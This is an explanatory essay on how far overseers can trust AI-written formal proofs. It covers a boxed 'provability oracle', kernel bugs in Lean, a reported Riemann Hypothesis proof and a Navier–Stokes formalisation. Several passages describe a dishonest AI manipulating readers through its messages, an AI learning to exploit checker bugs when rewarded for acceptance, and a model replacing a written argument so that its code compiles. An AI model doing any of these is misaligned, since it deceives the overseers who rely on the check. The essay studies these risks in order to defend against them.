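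The zero-knowledge guarantee protects the prover's secrets, not the verifier. It applies only to a prover that follows the protocol, so a dishonest AI could put anything in its messages. An overseer might worry about this if the AI can write text that manipulates its readers. One way to deal with the danger is to let no person read the proof.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, arrives at this idea through an imaginary conversation. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could still do harm. Alice proposes sealing it in a chamber on the Moon, then limiting its answers to a few bits. When she suggests asking it which of two policies is better, Bob replies that they would have no reason to trust the answer, because the AI could pick whichever policy suited its goals. Alice then proposes that people choose a theorem in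 advance and the AI try to prove it in ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory without the axiom of choice). A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 or 0, and then thermite destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work.

The proposal is safer than the question about policies, although each produces only one bit. An AI choosing between two policies controls the bit completely, whereas an AI asked to prove a theorem cannot get a 1 for a statement that doesn't follow from the axioms, provided the checker is sound. Its only control over the bit is whether to submit a valid proof, if it has one. It might also send a signal by answering early or late, but people can prevent that by releasing every verdict at a fixed time.

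Bob next objects that the system is now useless. When Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, he asks how that would save the world. Bob speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works on the risks of advanced AI, and says that its researchers hardly ever know exactly which theorem they need. Most of their work is deciding what to prove. He says that if they had always had the box, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own would be ahead by perhaps a month. Alice then offers to let the AI suggest theorems, and Bob replies that this would give it back a rich channel for influencing people.

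The objection is strongest for open-ended research and weaker where the user needs only the answer. A comment under Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes the box as equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that finds out whether any assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Engineers already use SAT solvers to look for faults in chip designs. An engineer who learns that no input can make a circuit give the wrong answer can discard the proof.

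An overseer can also learn much more than one bit by asking a series of questions. Suppose they want the smaller factor of a product of two 300-digit primes. They can ask the AI to prove either that the product has a prime factor below some limit or that it has none, then use the verdict to halve the remaining range. Whichever statement is true has a short proof based on the factors. After about 1,000 questions, the overseer knows the smaller factor without having read anything the AI wrote. The same method could extract a design that meets a formal specification, one bit at a time. If many designs meet it, the overseer can ask for the first in alphabetical order, so that the AI cannot choose which one they get.

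The AI can still refuse to answer. If the overseer stops at the first failure, the AI can choose only where the series ends, which gives it about 10 bits of influence in the example. If the overseer moves on to other questions after each failure, the AI may be able to steer them towards the questions it prefers. The overseer also learns little from a failure, since the AI may be withholding a proof.

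Bare verdicts would be far more powerful if people could trust a "no". *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* describes an ideal oracle that always says correctly whether a statement is provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic. Such an oracle could determine whether any computer program ever stops, because if a program stops, there is a proof that it does, however long. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stop when it finds one. If the oracle said there was no proof that this program stops, Goldbach's conjecture would be true. Nobody can draw that conclusion when a real AI fails to produce a proof.

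Choosing good statements is also hard when the goal is not already mathematical. One reader who replied to *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* found only one item plausible. Using the oracle even for that item would first require defining "helpful, harmless, and honest" in a formal language.

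## What a machine check of a formal proof rules out

Alice's plan assumes that the proof checker is sound and that people have correctly formalized the theorem they want. But programmers have found bugs in Lean's kernel, and people have written formal statements that did not mean what they intended. When a proof assistant accepts a proof, an overseer therefore needs to know which doubts the check has removed.

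### Four sources of doubt

A claim with a formal proof can go wrong in four ways:

1. The proof contains a faulty inference, a step that does not follow from earlier ones.
2. The checker is faulty and accepts a proof that it should reject.
3. The proof relies on an extra axiom that nobody has justified, or the standard axioms contradict each other.
4. The formal statement does not say what its author meant.

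A passed check removes the first doubt, as long as the checker works. In a long proof, this may be nearly all the doubt, since small doubts about each step add up. The formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17,374,215 lines, so even one error per million lines would mean about 17 errors. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 24 years to read it and would miss some errors.

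The kernel allows extra axioms. Someone who adds the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom can prove it in one line, and the kernel will accept the proof because the inference is valid. But Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Mathlib uses three. The first treats two statements that imply each other as equal. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets it treat related objects as equal when it groups them. If the list for a new theorem includes any other axiom, the author has made an extra assumption.

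The list of axioms also exposes gaps. A Lean user can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean records this as an axiom. In the discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), Niels Voss collected past failures. In one, an old version of Lean had sometimes filled gaps with "sorry" without a warning, and some proofs published with the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 relied on this. Checking the list of axioms would have revealed the gaps.

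A list of the axioms a proof uses can't show that the three standard ones are consistent, and the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement says what its author meant.

### Adding the doubts together

Suppose a checker has accepted a proof, but the proof does not establish the intended claim. Then at least one of three things has happened:

- F: the proof contains a faulty inference and the checker missed it.
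- A: the axioms are inconsistent, or one of them is unjustified.
- S: the formal statement does not say what its author meant.

The probability that at least one of several things has happened is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so

P(the proof does not establish the claim) ≤ P(F) + P(A) + P(S)

This holds whether or not the three are independent. Each probability is the overseer's own, given that the checker accepted the proof. The claim may be true even if the proof fails, so the sum is also an upper limit on the probability that the claim is false.

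The numbers in this table are made up to show the arithmetic. Nobody has measured the real ones.

| | One checker accepts | Several checkers accept | People also study the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: missed faulty inference | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A: bad axioms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| S: wrong statement | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
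| Limit on the total | about 1 in 500 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 83,000 |

With these numbers, extra checkers make a missed inference a thousand times less likely but only halve the total chance of error. Adding more checkers after that barely helps, and the overseer gains more by having people read the statement.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026

The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. If he was right, the usual estimates of how many primes lie below a given number are about as accurate as they could be.

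On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof in a four-page note on his website. He and Claude had written the proof in Lean, and he released 175,187 files of code instead of a conventional paper. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge wrote that they had formalised their arguments without assumptions and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he admitted that he had not mastered some of the mathematics. Lean's kernel gives the same result for a file whether or not its author understands it.

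Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all 175,187 files without an error, then ran several separately written checkers and published a log of his checks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the running times from his log, which are surprisingly short for a proof of this length.

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| nanoda, written in Rust | Accepted the proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
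| con-leche | Accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean, written in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation |

Lean's own kernel had also accepted the files one by one. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the kernel was still checking the complete exported proof when Sutherland updated his log on 22 November.

Sutherland also looked at the axioms and the statement. The log covers five main theorems, including a generalised Riemann Hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all five depend only on the three standard axioms. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the Riemann Hypothesis exactly as Mathlib already stated it.

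The Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement on 21 November, one day after the announcement. Mint (2026) quotes them as certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative both endorsed the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the files by then, so a hardware fault on one machine is unlikely to explain the result. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and also found no errors.

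The communities ran their checks on an inert export, a file that contains the definitions and proof terms as plain data. Lean source files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a hostile one might interfere with the check. The export contains no programs to run. The overseer doesn't need to trust the program that produced the export, because the theorem holds if the file contains the right statement, the right definitions and a valid proof.

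The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not accepted the proof as one. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute later moved the problem to a list of "Active problems". The prize rules normally require publication in a refereed journal, then a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's board can relax the publication requirement on the advice of its scientific advisers. According to International Business Times, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize and that its rules came from "a pre-AI era".

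The delay isn't strong evidence against the proof, since no solution could have met these conditions within weeks. The conditions also require more than correctness, because mathematicians rarely accept an argument that none of them has understood.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Four months earlier, Lean's kernel had wrongly accepted a proof concerning the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is about a rule that halves a number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly to 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In 1937 Lothar Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has proved or refuted this.

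On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published a Lean proof that some number never reaches 1, which would refute the Collatz conjecture. He had made the proof with the help of AI, and it did not name the number. When Kumar went over the argument again, he found that the same method could prove "False", Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so the method could have proved the conjecture just as easily.

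Kiran Gopinathan, another researcher in the field, reduced the proof to a short example and reported it to Lean's developers on 28 July. They proposed a fix about an hour later and released it the same day, according to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026). Leonardo de Moura said that the kernel had failed to make a required check. The fault was therefore in the program, not in Lean's logic.

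It was Lean's second such correction in a week. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. Lean FRO's recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs, which uses a tool called Comparator, already blocked this attack but did not block the Collatz bug.

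Such bugs rarely affect honest users, because a proof has to use an unusual construction to trigger one. But an AI may learn to exploit them if developers reward it whenever the kernel accepts its proof, since it then gets the same reward for exploiting a bug as for proving a theorem.

Acceptance is also weaker evidence when valid proofs are rare. Suppose an AI submits 1,000 proofs of famous conjectures. One is valid, and each of the other 999 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of successfully exploiting a bug in the checker. Although the checker catches 99.9 per cent of invalid proofs, the overseer should expect it to accept about two proofs, one of them invalid.

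The overseer can sometimes ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the kernel. If Kumar's proof had named a number that falls into a loop without reaching 1, anyone could have followed the loop with a calculator. A number whose sequence grows forever couldn't be checked this way, because no finite calculation shows that it never comes back down.

### When a second checker helps

One precaution against a malicious proof is to run more than one kernel. Lean FRO (2026) lists several besides the original in C++, and runs a website where anyone can submit another. If two kernels disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Mario Carneiro found a bug in Lean's official kernel in 2025 while writing lean4lean.

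Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another, because programmers have written them in different languages. How much this helps depends on how closely their mistakes are related:

P(both accept a bad proof) = P(the first accepts it) × P(the second accepts it, given that the first did)

Suppose two kernels each accept 1 in 1,000 bad proofs. If their mistakes are independent, both accept only 1 in a million. If their mistakes come from the same bug, both accept the same 1 in 1,000. Two programmers can easily introduce the same bug if they misread the same rule or if one copies the other's code.

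The July bug partly supports the argument for several kernels, since nanoda did not have it. A proof that triggered the bug by accident would probably have failed in nanoda. But Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that nanoda had an unrelated bug. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, so that each kernel accepted it for a different reason. The developers fixed the nanoda bug before releasing the new version of Lean.

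Several checkers with different faults are enough to catch most accidental errors, but they may not stop a deliberate attack. A prover that knows a weakness in each checker may be able to write one false proof that exploits them all. The overseer then needs at least one checker with no weakness that the prover can find, so one good checker may be better than five flawed ones.

### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

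One way to get such a checker is to prove that it works. According to the joint statement, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

Testers can try only some of the files a checker might receive, but a correctness proof covers all of them, including any that a much more capable AI might design to fool the checker. If a checker skipped a necessary check, as Lean's kernel did in July, nobody could validly prove that it never accepts an incorrect proof, because that claim would be false.

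The overseer must still trust whatever is used to check the checker's own correctness proof. The overseer must also trust that the theorem about the checker matches what its author meant, that the compiler translates the checker correctly into machine code, and that the machine runs it correctly. But people can examine the correctness proof once, with as many tools as they like, and then use the checker on any number of new proofs. If the AI under scrutiny didn't write the checker or the correctness proof, it also has no opportunity to hide a weakness in either.

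It would be neater if the chain ended in a system that proved its own soundness. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out:

1. Suppose Lean could prove that a certain checker never accepts a proof of "False".
2. Suppose Lean could also prove that the checker accepts every valid Lean proof.
3. Lean could then prove that there is no valid Lean proof of "False", which means that Lean is consistent.
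4. By Gödel's theorem, Lean can prove this only if Lean is in fact inconsistent.

Someone proving a checker correct can get around this in several ways. They can show only that the program follows Lean's rules, without showing that the rules are consistent. They can limit the checker to a weaker part of Lean's logic that the full logic may be able to prove consistent. Or they can assume something stronger than Lean. Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC plus certain axioms about very large infinite sets is consistent. Proving that this larger system is consistent would require a still stronger one.

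A formal system would not become any more trustworthy by proving its own consistency, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

Mint reports that the two verified checkers address concerns about flaws in Lean's underlying logic. By Gödel's argument, they can do this only by relying on other assumptions. This is a minor worry for most overseers. Mathematicians have worked with similar axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, whereas people found two bugs in Lean's kernel within one week in July. If the axioms were inconsistent, much of ordinary mathematics would be in doubt too.

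### Whether the statement says what people meant

The July disproof of the Collatz conjecture failed because the kernel was faulty. Someone could also "disprove" the conjecture with a correct kernel by misstating it. Suppose they write in Lean that every natural number eventually reaches 1 under Collatz's rule. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and half of 0 is 0, so 0 never reaches 1 and the formal statement is false. Every correct checker would accept the disproof, but it would show nothing about the Collatz conjecture, which concerns only positive numbers.

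In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced on the Lean community's forum that he had formalised a condition equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, with no "sorry" in the proof. Five minutes later, Michael Rothgang pointed to a comment in the code that described its zeta function as a stub, or stand-in. The kernel doesn't check whether a definition matches the real zeta function, so it would accept one that makes zeta equal to 1 everywhere. That function has no zeros, so the claim that all its zeros lie on a certain line would be true and easy to prove.

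Mistakes like these are hard to notice because the checker reports no error. To find them, a person has to read the definitions that the formal statement relies on and compare the statement with the intended one, which takes far less time than reading the proof. Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis, for example, is only a few lines long. It states that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one.

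Loeffler and Stoll, not Alpöge and Claude, added this formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, along with the relevant theory, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which concerns primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. If their definitions had been badly wrong, they would probably have struggled to prove such well-known results from them. In December 2025, almost a year before Alpöge's announcement, Elliot Glazer wrote in the discussion Rute started that he thought people had already scrutinised the Riemann statement thoroughly.

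This history is reassuring because an AI looking for an easy way to get a proof accepted can't substitute an easier statement when people have fixed the statement beforehand. Comparator and similar tools rely on the same idea. A trusted person writes the theorem in a separate file with "sorry" in place of the proof, and the tool checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. The tool can't detect a mistake in how the trusted person wrote the theorem.

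Sutherland added a different kind of test. He checked whether Alpöge's result could be used to prove other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Some equivalents don't mention the zeta function at all. Jeffrey Lagarias found one about the divisors of whole numbers. The hypothesis is true exactly if, for every whole number n above 1,

sum of the divisors of n < H + e^H × ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

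For n = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, and the right-hand side is about 12.83. A reader can check what this inequality means much more easily than what a definition of the zeta function means. If Mathlib's statement were too weak, one probably could not derive such equivalents from it. Each equivalent is also a formal statement and may contain its own mistake, but several statements about different things are unlikely to be wrong in matching ways.

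The Riemann Hypothesis was an unusually favourable case because thousands of mathematicians know what it means and an accepted formal version existed before the proof did. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow argued that a minor lemma from a new preprint is considerably harder to deal with, since an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the one in the text. Lean FRO has started a public registry called Palomar to help with this. Lean FRO says the registry publishes the exact statement of each checked result, the libraries it depends on and reviewers' comments. Reviewers can then discuss a few lines of code without reading the proof, but they must still know what the author meant to claim.

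## Whether the formal proof vouches for the written one

Even a perfect check of the right statement covers only the Lean code. Most people who want to use a theorem read a paper about it and are told that a formal version has passed. OpenAI, for example, released its Navier–Stokes result as a 166-page paper with a separate Lean proof. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found the text very hard to read. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the physicist Gregory Eyink said he didn't think anyone had completely verified it. Much of the trust in the paper therefore depended on the Lean check.

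### Two tasks with one name

Autoformalisation is the translation of mathematical prose into a formal language by an AI. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that the word covers two tasks:

1. **Finding a formal proof of a given theorem.** The theorem already stands correctly in Lean, and the AI has a written proof as a guide. It succeeds if it produces any Lean proof of the theorem that compiles without "sorry" or extra axioms.
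2. **Translating a text faithfully.** The AI must express every definition, lemma and argument in Lean without changing its meaning. If it replaces a claim with a different one, it has failed, even if Lean accepts the replacement.

An AI can find a proof yet fail to translate one. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a faulty proof of the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. It claims that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1.

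Both claims are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1, and the factor x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 in this range, so the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean so that it compiled. The model returned a Lean proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it.

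A faithful translation would have contained the false factorisation, so Lean would have rejected it. The model could only produce code that compiled by departing from the text.

In another of their examples, the model replaced a correct proof with a different correct one. The theorem states that if A is a symmetric matrix (a square grid of numbers that stays the same when its rows become its columns), the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof first changes coordinates so that every entry of A off the diagonal becomes 0. The model skipped that step and showed directly that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Lean's acceptance is therefore not evidence that the change of coordinates was valid.

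A passed check shows that the theorem is true, which rules out one way for the written proof to be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that the correctness of the formal proof gives no information about the correctness of the written one. But a pass may barely reduce the remaining doubt. Suppose a reader already believes the theorem and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the written proof contains a false step. If the AI finds a Lean proof 95 per cent of the time when the written proof is sound and 80 per cent of the time when it isn't, the chance of a false step after a pass is still 17 per cent. If the AI could only translate the written proof faithfully, a pass would reduce that chance to zero.

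### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an unreleased internal model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and described two differences.

One is estimate (8.19), which limits how large the derivatives of φ can be when φ solves the equation Nφ = F on a torus, a square that wraps round at its edges. Here N takes the rate of change in one fixed direction. To limit the first m derivatives of φ, the paper uses limits on the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version needs limits on the first m + 5.

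The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Each writes F as a sum of waves, where a wave's frequency k is a pair of whole numbers of size |k|. In outline, the paper's argument goes as follows:

1. Limits on m + 4 derivatives of F force its waves to shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4).
2. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives enlarges it by a factor of about |k|^m.
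4. The result still shrinks like 1/|k|³.
5. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total is roughly the sum of r × 1/r³, or 1/r², which is finite.

The Lean proof uses a sum that shrinks like 1/|k|⁴, so it needs one more derivative than the written proof. On this rough calculation the written estimate looks correct, but Lean has checked only a weaker one. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in similar estimates elsewhere in the code.

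The other mismatch is in bound (10.19), which is part of an argument that two solutions must have the same velocity. The bound limits how much the difference in pressure can affect a region of radius R. In the table, B measures the size of the velocity difference, A measures how sharply it varies from place to place, and C is a constant.

| | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)] | C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)] |
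| When it holds | At almost every moment | At every moment |
| Main tool | A cited theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation that helps to recover pressure from velocity | An inequality that limits a function by its derivatives, and a simpler fact about the Riesz transform |

The two bounds have the same last term but otherwise differ, and only the Lean bound depends on A. The paper separately bounds B in terms of A, but that inequality goes in the wrong direction to remove A from the Lean bound. GPT-6 Astra may have chosen its route because the simpler fact was easier to prove in Lean than the cited theorem.

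Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking and that OpenAI has confirmed it. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes. They had told it where to look and what they suspected, so this does not show how many mismatches it would find unaided or how many false alarms it would raise.

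Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

This is plausible, since one model found the proof and another formalised it. But if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only the one that isn't in the paper, and that matters to a reader of the paper. OpenAI could answer that it never promised more, because it describes the code as formalising the "results presented in" the paper, and those need not include the arguments. But an estimate such as (8.19) is arguably a result too.

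### Why translations drift

An AI that has to produce a Lean proof usually writes a version based on the written proof, runs Lean, and revises the code until it compiles. Any revision that makes the code compile counts as progress, whether it supplies a missing detail, repairs a mistake or replaces the whole argument. If the written proof is wrong, the AI has to replace some of it to succeed.

One possible remedy is to have an AI translate the finished Lean proof back into prose, so that a reader could ignore the original paper. But someone still has to check that the new prose matches the Lean code, and Bastounis and colleagues argue that this is the same problem in the opposite direction.

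They also argue that faithful translation is hard in principle. In their example, a textbook author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark matters because r exists only if n does. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, for example, has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so no n lacks a solution and the author has defined neither n nor r. Lean can accept a translation anyway, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code then sets r to 1, while the text leaves r undefined.

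A faithful translator would have to detect that r does not exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always detect this when the equation has nine or more unknowns. For any computer program, mathematicians can construct an equation of this kind that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. The author's n then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

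This is harder than the halting problem, deciding whether a program stops on one given input, which no program can always do. With an oracle that answered every halting question, someone could ask about input 0, then 1, then 2, until they found one on which the program runs forever. But if there is no such input, the search never ends, and the theorem also rules out cleverer methods. Definitions with longer chains of "for some" and "for every" make the problem harder without limit, which is why Bastounis and colleagues call faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem".

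This result matters less in practice than it may seem to, because it applies only to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct report that none exists. A translator that may answer "I don't know" avoids the difficulty, though its usefulness depends on how often it would have to give that answer on ordinary papers. Similarly, AIs prove new theorems even though no program can decide which statements of arithmetic are provable.

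Most papers also prove that an object exists before they use it, so a translator can carry that proof over. If the proof is missing, the translator can flag the gap for a person. Nothing undecidable prevented a faithful version of (8.19), which needed only a slightly sharper sum. The mismatch more likely arose because Lean's acceptance did not depend on a faithful version.

Translations have also been unfaithful in practice for ordinary reasons. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Meta claimed in spring 2026 to have translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta had used other AIs to check that the translations were faithful, but members of the Lean community soon objected. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which Meta reported formalising 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. His comment concerns a single book, but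 it shows that an AI's assessment of faithfulness can differ greatly from an expert's.

### Measuring faithfulness

Lean's kernel cannot measure faithfulness, because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, illustrate this with Euclid's theorem that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts off the excess and reaches a contradiction. Lean also accepts a short proof that flips the triangle over and uses none of Euclid's steps.

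Mao and colleagues built Pistis, a system that translates a written proof sentence by sentence. They require a faithful translation to compile in Lean and meet five other conditions.

| Condition | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| The pieces into which the system divides the written proof make up the whole text, in order | A program |
| Each piece makes only one assertion | A human expert |
| The formal version of each assertion and its assumptions has the same meaning as the original | A human expert |
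| The formal assertions come in the same order as the written ones | A program |
| Each proposition that the text cites appears in the formal proof before the step that uses it | A program |

These conditions would have exposed the faulty proof about the cubic, because the false factorisation would have had to appear as a step and Lean would have rejected it. They would expose the mismatch in (8.19) only if the expert noticed that m + 5 should have been m + 4. Each comparison is much easier for the expert than judging a whole proof at once, but a 166-page paper would require a great many of them.

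Pistis translated the 92 propositions in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. Mao and colleagues identified at least 52 gaps in the proofs, including two wrong citations in the translated text they used. Human reviewers who did not know which system produced each proof preferred Pistis 2.89 times as often as an earlier formalisation, and an AI judge preferred it by 26 to 5 on the first book. These preferences don't measure how often a translation that meets all five conditions still departs from Euclid. Mao and colleagues argue that complete faithfulness is impossible because a formal proof must fill gaps the written one leaves open.

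*FaithSieve* (2026) uses Lean to check individual steps of a written proof, which narrows where a mistake could be. It still has to check that each Lean statement matches its step, because a translation can compile even if it drops an assumption, reverses an implication or substitutes an easier claim.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests translators by changing one number in the written mathematics and checking whether the Lean version reflects the change. A translator fails if it restores the original number. An overseer could estimate an error rate the same way, by planting 200 changes and counting how many fail to appear in the Lean code. This would not detect an AI that copies every number but replaces the argument.

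Small risks add up over a long paper. If each of 300 lemmas has an independent 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed mismatch, the chance of at least one mismatch is about 95 per cent.

### Relying on a written lemma

An overseer who wants to use one lemma from the paper only needs to find a theorem in the accepted Lean code that matches the lemma or is stronger. The rest of the paper need not be translated faithfully. The lemma is then true, even if the paper's argument for it is wrong. For (8.19), the code has only a weaker version, so the overseer can safely use the estimate with m + 5 derivatives but needs a separate check of the paper's estimate with m + 4.

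If nothing in the code matches the lemma, Lean's acceptance of the main theorem is little evidence for the lemma, because the formal proof may not use it. The theorem could be true even if the lemma is false, so a reader who finds a false lemma in the paper has not refuted the theorem.

A matching lemma also does not show that the written argument for it is correct, which matters to anyone who wants to use the same method elsewhere. Someone might trust the faulty proof about the cubic because Lean had accepted its "translation". They might then reuse its claim that x − 1 and (x + 1)² are both nonnegative when x ≥ −1, and conclude that (x − 1)(x + 1)² is never negative in that range, although it equals −1 at x = 0.

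## Fallible checkers, and checkers that check them

If no formal proof covers a written argument, someone has to read it, and readers make mistakes. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to applause in 1993. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that a reviewer then found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to repair. The readers of an AI's proof may be people or language models. Neither is sound in the strict sense, so an overseer needs to know how often they err and how easily a prover can exploit their errors.

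### False alarms and missed flaws

A checker can object to a sound step, which is a false alarm, or accept a faulty one, which is a miss. Even rare false alarms matter in a long proof, because the proof passes only if every step does. If a checker has a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to each sound step, independently of the others, a sound proof of 200 steps passes with probability 0.995^200, or about 37 per cent.

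Counting an objection only when a second, independent reading confirms it lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.0025 per cent per step, so the two readings together reject a sound 200-step proof only 0.5 per cent of the time. But they also miss more flaws. If each reading overlooks a given flaw 10 per cent of the time, both notice it only 81 per cent of the time, so the miss rate rises from 10 to 19 per cent.

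To see what a miss rate does to an overseer's confidence, ignore false alarms and suppose that a proof is as likely to be sound as flawed. The checker accepts every sound proof and 10 per cent of flawed ones. Once it has accepted this proof,

P(sound, given acceptance) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

One reading by a mediocre checker has therefore raised even odds to 91 per cent.

### A prover that can try again

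The 91 per cent assumes that the AI submits a single proof. Now suppose that half the time the AI has a sound proof and submits it, and the other half it has none and keeps submitting different flawed proofs until one passes. If the checker misses each flawed proof with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N gets through is 1 − (1 − m)^N. With m at 10 per cent:

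| Flawed proofs the AI can try | Chance that one passes | Chance that an accepted proof is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 91% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 50% |

With 100 attempts, acceptance leaves the overseer almost exactly where they started.

The checker still catches about 90 of every 100 flawed proofs in the last row, just as it does in the first. Its average error rate describes a typical flawed proof, but the AI's search picks out the unusual ones that the checker gets wrong. To work out how far to trust an accepted proof, a reader therefore needs to know both the checker's accuracy and how many other proofs the AI tried.

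The AI doesn't have to intend any of this. Training that rewards acceptance is a form of search, because it reinforces whatever got past the checker, so even the first proof an overseer sees may be the result of thousands of attempts. Human readers face a similar problem. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, but "AI has broken that signal" because its answers look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

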